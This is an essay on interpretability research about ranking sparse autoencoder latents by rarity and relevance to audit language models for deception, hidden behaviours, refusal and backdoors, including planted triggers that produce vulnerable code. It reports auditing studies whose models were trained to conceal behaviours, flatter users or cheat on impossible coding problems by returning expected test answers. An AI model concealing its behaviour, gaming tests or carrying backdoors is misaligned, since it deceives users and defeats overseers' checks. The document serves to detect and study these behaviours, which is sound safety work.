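*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of hidden behaviors, but its SAE tool doesn't weight latents by rarity. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviors that it doesn't disclose when asked, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the model using one tool, then lists ten behaviors the model might have, and succeeds if at least one is right.

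The SAE tool runs the model on 50 general questions and keeps the 50 latents with the highest activation at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removes latents whose descriptions concern syntax or other low-level properties, and discards tokens whose remaining latents don't form a coherent theme. The first filter has the same purpose as IDF, but it judges latents by their descriptions instead of their frequency. It would probably have removed the punctuation latents that survived rarity weighting in the list for "gold". But it depends on the descriptions being right, while a frequency count doesn't use them.

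Latents gave the investigator little benefit overall. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary questioning alone and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool. The most favorable case for latents that Sheshadri and colleagues describe is a model that is skeptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this skepticism in one of 16 runs without the SAE and in eight of 16 with it, after seeing latents for AI governance and criticism of government. It identified the skepticism in 15 of 16 runs with each of two black-box tools. The researchers had developed their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the improvement may be smaller on models they hadn't used for tuning.

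A better ranking wouldn't have helped in every failure. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The tool showed the investigator a relevant latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked whether the model was faking its solutions.

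## Rarity compared with scores that use examples of the behavior

The relevance weight reduces to IDF when a search engine has no examples of relevant documents. An auditor often has examples, such as transcripts in which the model lied. The auditor can combine these with similar transcripts in which the model was honest to form a contrast set, then count how often each latent is active in each group.

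When all the lies in a set of examples concern refunds, a contrast set of honest answers about refunds can separate a latent for lying from one for refunds, which IDF can't do. The refund latent is equally common in the lies and the honest answers, so its relevance weight is about zero, however rare refunds are elsewhere. Once such examples exist, it isn't clear that rarity adds anything.

### Two latents and 400 prompts

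In a new example, the contrast set has 200 prompts on which the model deceives and 200 on which it is honest. Latent B is active on 20 deceptive prompts and 2 honest ones, and latent D on 190 and 40. Counted over these 400 prompts, their IDFs are

$$\text{B: } \ln\frac{400}{22} = 2.90 \qquad\qquad \text{D: } \ln\frac{400}{230} = 0.55$$

IDF gives B a higher weight, but only because B is active on fewer prompts. A latent active on 2 deceptive prompts and 20 honest ones would also have an IDF of 2.90.

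The relevance weight uses the labels. Let $R$ of the $N$ prompts be deceptive, and let the latent be active on $n$ prompts, $r$ of them deceptive. Robertson and Spärck Jones add 0.5 to each count so that a zero can't make the weight infinite:

$$w = \underbrace{\ln\frac{r+0.5}{R-r+0.5}}_{\text{deceptive prompts}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{N-n-R+r+0.5}{n-r+0.5}}_{\text{honest prompts}}$$

For the two latents this gives

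$$\text{B: } \ln\frac{20.5}{180.5} + \ln\frac{198.5}{2.5} = -2.175 + 4.374 = 2.20$$

$$\text{D: } \ln\frac{190.5}{10.5} + \ln\frac{160.5}{40.5} = 2.898 + 1.377 = 4.28$$

The relevance weight ranks D above B. The weight's honest-prompts term is a rarity weight in Croft and Harper's form, computed only over those prompts, so the relevance weight already gives higher scores to latents that are rare where the behavior is absent. Multiplying it by IDF would count rarity twice and rank B first again, by 6.4 to 2.4.

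### False alarms and misses

B's activity is a stronger sign of a lie than D's, even though D has the higher weight. B is active ten times as often on deceptive prompts as on honest ones (10% against 1%), while D is active only 4.75 times as often (95% against 20%). Most of D's weight comes from the evidence its inactivity provides. D is inactive on 5% of deceptive prompts and 80% of honest ones, so finding it inactive cuts the odds of deception by a factor of 16, whereas finding B inactive hardly changes them.

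| | Latent B | Latent D |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive prompts flagged | 10% | 95% |
| Honest prompts flagged | 1% | 20% |
| Share of flagged prompts that are deceptive (precision) | 91% | 83% |

An auditor would want B if false alarms are a serious problem, for example if each one blocks an answer to a customer or takes up a day of an investigator's time. D is better if misses are a serious problem and an easy second check is available, such as having another model read every flagged transcript. D is also the better starting point for explaining the behavior, because B is absent from 90% of the lies. The offer weight, which Robertson proposed for choosing terms, is higher for D (3.2) than for B (0.2).

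This comparison treats latents one at a time. Ten latents like B, each active on a different tenth of the deceptive prompts, would together flag all the deceptive prompts and at most 10% of the honest ones, which is half of D's rate. If an SAE has split deception into narrow latents like these, a ranking by relevance weight could place all ten below D, even though together they would make a better detector.

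### How the scores in use treat rare latents

Researchers who have examples of a behavior mostly score latents by comparing activations instead of counting prompts. These scores vary in how they treat rare latents, but none of the four below favors them.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, study reward models, which rate answers and guide the training of language models. Their data are about 102,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled as chosen and one as rejected. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the reward model and added up each latent's activations at the last token of every sentence. With $h^+$ as a latent's total over the chosen answers and $h^-$ as its total over the rejected ones, the score is

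$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all latents. Without $C$, a latent active once on a chosen answer and never on a rejected one would get the maximum score of 1. With it, a latent far less active than average scores close to zero. If every active prompt counts as 1, B beats D by 0.82 to 0.65 when $C$ is zero, but D wins whenever $C$ is above 6.4. The constant therefore pushes rare latents down the list, whereas IDF pushes them up.

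GPT-4o then rated the top latents for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 rated highest. To test these latents, they used them to find the pairs that taught safety most strongly, swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the top 5%, and trained a new reward model. For the smaller of their two models, accuracy on a safety benchmark fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 89.4% to 91.3%. Swapping the labels on a random 5% left safety accuracy at 92.8%. Swapping them on the pairs with the largest gap in reward lowered safety accuracy to 77.7%, but also lowered chat accuracy to 57.5%.

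This is good evidence that the 32 latents track safety specifically. But it tests the score and GPT-4o's ratings together, and gives little evidence about how strongly a score should penalize rarity. Making $C$ ten times smaller or larger weakened the attack when Shi and colleagues swapped 0.5% of the labels, but strengthened it slightly when they swapped 5%.

GPT-4o's filter was probably important, because "chosen" doesn't always mean safe in these data. In one pair, the chosen answer gives advice on committing fraud in online marketplaces. Even accurate labels can mislead if the two sides differ in wording. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* warns that latents found by comparing reasoning-style text with ordinary text may respond to words and styles common in the reasoning-style text. Another version of the study, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning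 Features in Language Models* (2026), offers an explanation. If a behavior can take many forms but reliably comes with the same few words, a sparse dictionary can keep those words and lose the rest. For example, if every lie in a dataset began with "to be honest", a latent found by comparing the lies with honest statements might respond to that phrase rather than to lying.

He and colleagues chose their refusal latent from a single example, in which a user asks how to hack into a computer and the model declines in eleven words. They kept every latent active on at least five tokens of the refusal:

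$$\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{refusal}} \mathbf{1}[a_j(t) > 0] \ \ge\ 5$$

where $a_j(t)$ is the activation of latent $j$ at token $t$. They then steered with each remaining latent and picked the most effective. The five-token rule rewards frequency within the refusal and does nothing to exclude latents that are active on all text, so the steering test had to do that. IDF could have removed many of them at almost no cost.

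The single example also had no harmless counterpart. On WildGuard, a test set of harmful and harmless requests, steering Qwen3-4B with the chosen latent raised refusals of harmful requests from 41% to 55% and refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 31%. Both increases suited He and colleagues, who wanted the model to refuse any request. An auditor looking for the latent that determines when a model refuses would need harmless requests in the contrast set.

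A contrast can also have more than two sides. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, fine-tuned three open models on question-and-answer sets in which between 0% and 100% of the facts were new to the model, in seven steps. The more new facts a model learned, the more often it gave wrong answers to other questions. MoRFI looks for latents whose average activation rises or falls steadily across the seven steps, which it measures with Spearman's rank correlation:

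$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{7\,(7^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a step's rank by share of new facts and its rank by the latent's activation. A steady rise gives $\rho = 1$, and a steady fall gives $\rho = -1$. A latent must pass this test and a second trend test at the 5% level. It must also be among the 1,000 largest changes in its direction in each of 1,000 random resamples of the prompts. Between 160 and 713 latents per model and direction met these conditions. Because the method ranks latents by the change in their average activation, a latent active on very few tokens needs a very large change to qualify.

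The intermediate steps made a considerable difference. A simple comparison of the two extremes, selecting the same number of latents, found only 18% to 41% of the latents MoRFI chose. Dimakopoulos and colleagues then steered with the top latents from the simple comparison that MoRFI had rejected, and accuracy improved in only 108 of 480 trials. MoRFI's best latent beat the best rejected one in 11 of 12 groups, but MoRFI had an advantage because its best latents were picked from 160 to 713 candidates and the best rejected ones from 40. The behavior studied was factual error, and applying the method to deception would require fine-tuning a series of models to deceive by increasing amounts.

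Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. The small model SmolLM2-360M learned to write database code open to attack if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. Kumar trained one SAE on the difference between the model's activations after and before fine-tuning. For comparison, he trained a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that encodes both sets of activations together. Each latent's score was

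$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-F)$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged samples that contain the trigger, $R$ is the share of trigger samples flagged, and $F$ is the share of other samples flagged. The best latent of the difference SAE scored 0.40, with perfect precision and no false alarms, and the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01.

A score of 0.40 is the highest possible here. Kumar counted a latent as active only on its strongest 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500, so even a perfect latent could flag only a quarter of the 500 samples that contained the trigger. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly determines these figures. The same threshold gives every regularly active latent an identical document frequency, so rarity can't affect the ranking. The crosscoder's best score was 0.01, while a latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, which suggests that the crosscoder's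 latents were hardly ever active on these samples. The labels record the trigger rather than the unsafe code, so the successful latent may simply represent the year 2024.

### Chance findings among 131,072 latents

Searching a whole dictionary turns up many latents that match the labels by chance. Suppose none of 131,072 latents is related to deception, and an auditor tests each one at the 5% level. Up to about 6,554 would pass. If 50 of the latents were relevant and all passed, they would make up less than 1% of those that passed.

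The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A latent then passes only if the probability of a result at least as good by chance is below 0.00000038. D passes easily. B fails, because the probability that at least 20 of its 22 active prompts would be deceptive by chance is about 0.00004. Among 131,072 latents as rare as B, about five would do at least as well by chance.

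A latent that is active on no honest prompts would have to be active on at least 21 deceptive ones to pass. Rarer latents can't pass in a contrast set of this size, even if they are active only on deception. If a latent is active on three prompts, all deceptive, that is almost no evidence that it is related to deception, because a random latent active on three prompts has a one in eight chance of the same result. IDF therefore gives its highest weights to the latents for which the examples provide the least evidence.

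False-discovery control is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false matches in the final list, for example to 10%, rather than trying to prevent even one. The standard version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the latents from lowest to highest chance probability and keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th probability is at most $0.1\,k/131{,}072$. The threshold rises with the length of the list, so B would qualify if fifty or so other latents had evidence at least as strong. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this procedure but shows that a latent's association with an output generally doesn't determine the effect of changing the latent. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) addresses this by applying false-discovery control to the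 results of ablations.

Latents are often correlated, which complicates these guarantees. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, handles correlation with model-X knockoffs. For each latent, the method generates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection to the labels of its own. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the real and fake latents together. If $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the weights it gives to latent $j$ and its fake, the latent's score is

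$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A useless latent is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. Let $U(t)$ be the number of latents that score $t$ or more, and $L(t)$ the number that score $-t$ or less. The method sets its threshold at the lowest positive $t$ that satisfies

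$$\frac{1 + L(t)}{U(t)} \le 0.1$$

and accepts every latent that scores at least that much.

Enkhbayar tested this method on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, using an SAE for the very small model Pythia-70M. The method accepted 129 of 512 latents, so at most 11 had a score as far below zero as the threshold was above it. The top-ranked latent was active on 74% of the sentences and the third-ranked on 5%, which would give them IDFs of 0.30 and 2.96. So both common and rare latents can be informative, at least about a property like sentiment that nearly every review has.

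The method in its present form is poorly suited to rare behaviors. It needs more examples than latents, so Enkhbayar first discarded all but the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, which he notes "may miss rare but important features". Even with no negative scores, the fraction can't be 0.1 or less unless at least ten latents qualify, so the method would usually return nothing if deception depended on three latents. The 10% guarantee also assumes that the fakes imitate the real latents well, but Enkhbayar draws the fakes from a bell-shaped distribution, and most SAE activations are zero.

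Enkhbayar's conclusion that the 383 rejected latents are noise or spurious correlations goes too far, because the method limits false matches but not misses. A latent can also be rejected because a near-duplicate already supplies the same information.

### A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 prompts

Half of the prompts in the contrast set are deceptive, which makes both B and D look far more precise than they would be in use. Suppose the model deceives on one prompt in 10,000, and the auditor monitors a million prompts, 100 of them deceptive. B would flag 10 deceptive prompts and 9,999 honest ones. D would flag 95 deceptive prompts and 199,980 honest ones. About one in 1,000 of the prompts flagged by B would be deceptive, and about one in 2,100 of those flagged by D.

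B would have to flag only about one honest prompt in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be real. A contrast set with 200 honest prompts is too small to establish a rate that low. Two false alarms in 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Kumar's best latent had no false alarms in 2,000 samples, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, if the trigger appeared once in 10,000 prompts, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real.

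Rarity is useful here even to an auditor with plenty of examples. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts on which the model deceives, and let $p$ be the share of those that activate the latent. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,\pi}{n/N}$$

where $n/N$ is the latent's document frequency in the traffic that the auditor monitors. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln(\text{precision}) = \ln p + \ln\frac{N}{n} + \ln \pi$$

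The last term is the same for every latent, so ranking latents by precision is the same as ranking them by $\ln p$ plus IDF. The labelled examples give $p$, and unlabelled traffic gives the IDF. This use of IDF doesn't require the doubtful assumption that $p$ is the same for every latent.

Unlabelled traffic is also much easier to collect than examples of honesty, and it can give a different estimate of how rare a latent is. The honest prompts in a contrast set resemble the deceptive ones by design, so B may be active far less often in ordinary use than the 1% measured on those prompts. If B were active on only 30 of the million prompts, 10 of them deceptive, a third of its alarms would be correct. The auditor would still need enough deceptive examples to estimate $p$, because a latent active on one of the 200 could be active there by chance.

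### Where IDF is still the best available weight

With a single example, labels add nothing to rarity. Suppose an auditor has one transcript of a lie and treats the rest of a large corpus as honest. Then $R$ and $r$ are both 1 for every latent active on the transcript, and the relevance weight becomes

$$w = \ln 3 + \ln\frac{N-n+0.5}{n-0.5}$$

With one example, the first term is a constant, so the ranking is the same as by IDF. With ten examples, a latent active on all of them gains 4.9 over a latent active on one, as much as it would gain from being 133 times rarer in the corpus. Collecting nine more examples of lying is therefore likely to improve the list more than refining the rarity weight.

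An auditor who doesn't know what behavior to look for can't collect examples of it. Two hundred transcripts of lies won't reveal that the model also steers customers toward one company's products. Weighting a transcript's activations by IDF requires no guess about the behavior, only a reference corpus of similar conversations. The resulting list of features may suggest a behavior, which the auditor can then test for with a contrast set. There is little evidence that these lists help. TF-IDF did no better than raw activation in Pando, although the behavior there wasn't rare.

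## Rare features that are missing from the dictionary or fire unreliably

An SAE may have no latent for a rare feature, and a latent that it does have may be active on one sentence but not on another with the same meaning. By contrast, a search engine indexes a word even if it appears in only three documents, and searching for that word returns all three.

### Why training favors frequent concepts

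Training an SAE reduces its average error over the training text. If a concept occurs on a share $q$ of tokens, a dedicated latent that reduces the error on those tokens by $\Delta$ reduces the average error by $q\Delta$. The dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so training tends to use them where $q\Delta$ is largest. A concept found on one token in ten million would need a $\Delta$ 10,000 times as large as a concept found on one token in 1,000 to reduce the average error by the same amount. The training text also contains few examples of the rarer concept.

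In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects whether it has its own latent, using three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They tested 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and checked whether any of the most active latents had a description that singled out the concept. Frequent names usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of "alive" latents, meaning those active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were alive. They estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion alive latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

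If the same relation holds for the 131,072-latent dictionaries common for open models, a concept needs to occur on about one token in 131,000 to have an even chance of having a latent. If prompts are 1,000 tokens long and the concept occurs once in each prompt that mentions it, that is one prompt in 131, or an IDF of 4.9. Many concepts with a higher IDF would have no latent to weight. This is a rough extrapolation from single-word names to other kinds of concept, and from one model to others.

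The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's, so the frequencies alone can't show whether the model or the SAE had failed to learn a rare concept. In at least one case, the SAE had failed. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them.

A missing latent doesn't always mean that the information is missing. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Studies of image SAEs have found both missing concepts and concepts that can be detected without a dedicated latent. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on bird photographs learned no latent for purple underparts, which very few of the birds had. But in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*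 (2026), SAEs trained without images of tench, a kind of fish, could still detect it, though less accurately than other classes. Rarity weighting is unhelpful when a rare concept is represented by a combination of common latents, because it lowers the weight of every latent in the combination.

Refusal is a safety-relevant example. Earlier research found a single direction in a model's activations that largely controls whether it refuses. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that, for a small Qwen chat model, SAEs trained on web text couldn't rebuild this direction from a few interpretable latents. An SAE trained on chat data did better, and its latents were more useful for steering. The gap seems smaller for Gemma. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the reconstructed direction had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.86 with an ordinary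 SAE and 0.98 with one trained further on chats.

Chance also affects which latents a dictionary contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. When the SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of them. A latent missing from one SAE may therefore exist in another trained on the same text.

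### Training on text where the concept is common

One remedy is to change the training text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, November 2024) introduced specialized SAEs. The method starts with a small sample of text on a subject, retrieves similar text from a large corpus, and continues training an existing SAE on the result. For physics, this expanded 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. A retrieval model that compares meanings found better training text than BM25, whose selections worked especially poorly when the test text had a different format.

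Muhamed and colleagues estimated how many rare concepts an SAE covered by listing the ten tokens that each latent promotes most strongly in the model's output. They counted a token as covered if it appeared on any latent's list. The specialized SAE covered considerably more of the rare tokens in physics papers than an SAE trained further on general text. Token coverage is only a proxy, since a rare token isn't always a rare concept, and a behavior such as deception has no token of its own.

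They also changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which can stay low even if a few examples have large errors. Tilted risk minimization replaces the average over $N$ examples with

$$\tilde L_t = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. As the tilt $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 2, and the fourth example has 25% of the influence on the next training step. With $t = 1$, the tilted loss is 3.7 and the fourth example has 95% of the influence.

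In a tiny model trained on children's stories, tilting reduced error on rare tokens but slightly raised average error. For physics, a larger tilt shifted coverage toward rare tokens. But Muhamed and colleagues scaled each SAE's curve to end at 100%, so the comparison shows how coverage was distributed, not whether the tilted SAE covered more rare tokens in total. Tilting also favors anything hard to reconstruct, which could include garbled text as well as rare concepts.

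Tilting can also make rarity weighting less effective. Muhamed and colleagues found that tilting encourages broader latents, which combine rare concepts with more common ones. A broad latent is active more often, so it has a lower IDF, even if it is the only latent that covers the rare concept.

Their most practical test used a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. They removed latents that made it rely on gender, then measured accuracy on the group it classified worst. Accuracy on that group was 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with a specialized one. Retraining the classifier afterwards almost closed the gap (89.0% and 89.5%). The result supports choosing relevant training text, but gender is a common concept, so the test provides little evidence about rare ones.

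Training an SAE on text from a single field has similar benefits. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs reproduced 15% to 20% more of the variation in the model's activations than general SAEs of the same size. However, a concept that occurs on one token in ten million would appear only about five times in the training text, unless it was more common in medicine.

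Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, keep the general SAE and train a second one, with 1,024 latents, to predict the first one's errors in a chosen field. On United Nations debates, this raised the share of variation explained from about 0.69 to 0.77, with almost no change on general text. Retraining the whole SAE raised the share on the debates to 0.85 but cut it on general text from 0.72 to 0.52.

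Training the second SAE took a billion tokens of text from each field, and a comparable collection of real deception by language models is unlikely to exist. Its latents would also be hard to rank by rarity. On general text, adding the second SAE raised the number of active latents per token by at most one, so nearly all 1,024 of its latents would have high IDFs whatever they represent. Researchers would have to compute IDFs on text from the same field to tell them apart.

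### Choosing an SAE by its safety latents

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on material about pornography, politics, violence and terror, and published descriptions of 1,758 related latents. Deception and refusal were not among the four subjects. Describing every latent in every candidate SAE would have required too many resources, so they first needed a more efficient way to choose an SAE.

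They had a language model rewrite texts to remove one concept and keep everything else, such as changing "revealing" clothes to "modest attire". For each latent, they calculated the share of pairs in which it was active on the original but not on the rewrite. They scored each SAE by the number of latents with a share above 25% and by the average share over all latents. The table shows five SAEs for the same layer, each with 20,480 latents. They differ in $k$, the maximum number of latents active at a token.

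| $k$ | Reconstruction error | Latents above 25% | Average share | Safety latents described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 4.2% | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 11.7% | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 4.3% | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 0.9% | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 1.0% | 0 |

The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error had no usable safety latents. This is probably partly because, with $k = 2{,}000$, about a tenth of the dictionary can be active at each token, so most latents may be active somewhere in both versions of a text. The scores and the final count also aren't independent tests, because Weng and colleagues used similar pairs to select latents for description. Still, the results are a good reason not to choose an SAE for safety work by its reconstruction error alone.

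A latent qualified for description if at least 75% of the texts that activated it contained the concept and it was active on more than 20% of the texts with the concept. The second condition removes latents that are active on few of the texts with the concept, and these latents often have the highest IDFs.

### Latents that drop out when the wording changes

A latent's sensitivity is the probability that it is active on text similar to text that activated it before. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) estimated this by having a language model write ten new passages like a latent's existing examples, then counting how many activated it. Most latents in a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B had high sensitivity, but of 1,347 latents with good descriptions, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Sensitivity was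 almost uncorrelated with how often a latent was active (−0.06). But the study excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, so it didn't test the rarest ones.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about rarity in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026). They tested TopK SAEs, which score every latent at each token, keep only the $k$ highest scores, and then set any negative scores to zero. They trained these SAEs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts. They called latents "rare" if they were active on 0.5% to 5% of a separate sample, and "common" if they were active on at least half of it.

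Increasing $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the dictionary size had little effect. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction error would favor SAEs whose rare latents are less sensitive.

The likely mechanism is the cutoff between the latents that the SAE keeps and those it discards. Suppose the SAE keeps the $k = 3$ highest-scoring latents, and the top four scores are 9.0, 6.0, 2.10 and 2.08. It sets the fourth latent to zero. If a paraphrase lowers the third score by 0.03, the SAE keeps the fourth latent instead of the third. With a larger $k$, the cutoff falls further down the list, where scores are closer together. The share of texts with a gap of less than 0.01 at the cutoff rose from 10% to 54% as $k$ went from 32 to 128.

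Huang and colleagues divided active latents into eight equal groups by their distance above the cutoff. After a paraphrase, 94% of the latents in the closest group stopped firing, compared with 0.6% in the farthest. They found a similar pattern in a public SAE for Gemma 2 9B that gives each latent its own threshold instead of ranking the latents. In that SAE, the share that stopped firing fell from 62% nearest the threshold to 1.5% farthest from it.

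The evidence that distance from the cutoff matters is strong, but the evidence about rarity is weaker. Huang and colleagues conclude that the loss is concentrated in rare latents, but their detailed results show about the same loss for latents of medium frequency. Between their main small and large SAEs, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents, from 0.683 to 0.617 for medium ones, and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. In some of the SAEs trained on less data, rare latents were more sensitive than medium ones. Common latents have an easier test, since a latent active on 90% of all texts will still be active on most paraphrases even if it has nothing to do with their meaning.

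The study also left out most of the latents that IDF weights heavily. About 8,760 of the 11,890 alive latents in the large SAE were too rare even for the "rare" group. The average latent in Yang and colleagues' dictionary, active on 0.087% of tokens, would also have been too rare. So neither study shows how reliable the rarest latents are.

To reduce dropouts, Huang and colleagues added a penalty to training. If latent $i$ is active on a text, its score $a_i(x')$ on the paraphrase $x'$ should be above the scores just below the cutoff:

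$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\ \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\bigr)$$

Here $B(x')$ is a kind of average of the eight scores just below the cutoff, $\gamma$ is a small safety margin, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On texts not used to design the method, rare latents' sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The method had little effect on Gemma 2 9B (0.647 without it and 0.639 with it). Simply forcing a wider gap at the cutoff quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents less sensitive.

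Some of the improvement may come from latents being active more often on any text. In a further check, the share of rare latents that stayed active on a paraphrase of the same text rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 45.2% to 50.7%. The figures for unrelated texts are surprisingly high for rare latents, possibly because Huang and colleagues averaged each text's activations over its tokens before applying the SAE. Because of this averaging, the results may not carry over to single tokens.

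### The effect on IDF

Dropouts make a latent look rarer than the feature it represents. Suppose $m$ of $N$ prompts contain the feature, and the latent is active on a share $s$ of them and nowhere else. Its IDF is

$$\ln\frac{N}{s\,m} = \ln\frac{N}{m} + \ln\frac{1}{s}$$

A latent that fires less reliably gets a higher weight. A latent with a sensitivity of 0.2 gains 1.6 in IDF, as much as if its feature were five times rarer. But it is also inactive on four out of five transcripts that contain the feature, and no weight can put it on the list for those transcripts because its activation is zero.

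Small counts also make IDF less certain, though the logarithm reduces the effect. If a latent is active on three of 100,000 prompts, a 95% interval for the expected count runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to IDFs from 12.0 to 9.3. Even 9.3 is well above the IDF of a latent active on 100 prompts, which is 6.9.

### Minimum counts, smoothing and caps

Three simple changes limit the weight of very rare latents. A minimum count excludes latents active on too few prompts. Smoothing adds a constant to every count before taking the logarithm, and a cap sets a maximum weight. The table compares the three changes for a corpus of 100,000 prompts.

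| Prompts that activate the latent | 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IDF | undefined | 10.4 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Minimum count of 100 | excluded | excluded | excluded | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Smoothing, adding 100 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Cap at 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 4.6 |

The minimum count is the riskiest choice for rare behaviors. If a model deceives on one prompt in 10,000, a perfect latent for deception would be active on only ten of 100,000 prompts, and the minimum would exclude it. Smoothing and caps keep the latent on the list but make its rank depend more on activation strength. In the earlier example of three latents, either smoothing or a cap would rank the latent active on 1,000 prompts above the one active on three. The 0.5 that standard BM25 adds to each count is too small to have this effect.

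The right cap depends on the size of the corpus. A cap that suits 100,000 prompts would be too low for ten million, where a latent active on 1,000 prompts has an IDF of 9.2 and a count large enough to trust. It is therefore easier to choose the smallest count worth trusting and calculate the cap from that.

A larger reference corpus makes rare counts more reliable but takes more compute. For a latent active on one prompt in 10,000, researchers would need a million prompts to reach an expected count of 100. At 500 tokens per prompt, the model and the SAE would have to process 500 million tokens. A corpus targeted at the suspected behavior provides examples for learning what a latent represents with less compute, but researchers should still count the latent's frequency over ordinary conversations.

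Testing for dropouts takes less work, because an auditor could just paraphrase the transcript under study ten times and note which of the top 50 latents stay active. Some latents would drop out because they depend on a particular wording, but others only because they were just above the cutoff, so dropping out isn't enough reason to discard a latent. The test also can't find a feature that has no latent in the dictionary. For that, the auditor would need a different SAE or a method that doesn't use one.

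## Safety-relevant features that are common, shared or silent

Even with a complete and reliable dictionary, rarity weighting could miss safety-relevant features, because an uncommon behavior doesn't have to depend on uncommon latents. A model might refuse or lie using latents that are active in most conversations, or several latents that also serve other behaviors. It might also misbehave because a latent that normally prevents the behavior stays inactive.

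### Latents that are active on much of all text

IDF gives almost no weight to dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and so probably appear in nearly every prompt.

Sun and colleagues found that dense latents in Gemma-2-2B tend to form pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair represents a position along one line. The useful information is then which latent is active and how strongly, but document frequency measures only how often each one appears.

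The kinds of dense latent vary by layer. In early layers, some distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in". In the final layer, 20% of dense latents are for the next token's first letter, and another 40% lie partly along directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next.

The dense latents in the middle layers are the most interesting for safety, because some seem to change meaning with the context. A pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and health care from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with each latent and asked a language model which idea the resulting text was closer to. For the pairs that worked best, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A latent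 like this could represent something important in one conversation and something trivial in the next, and it would have a low IDF in both.

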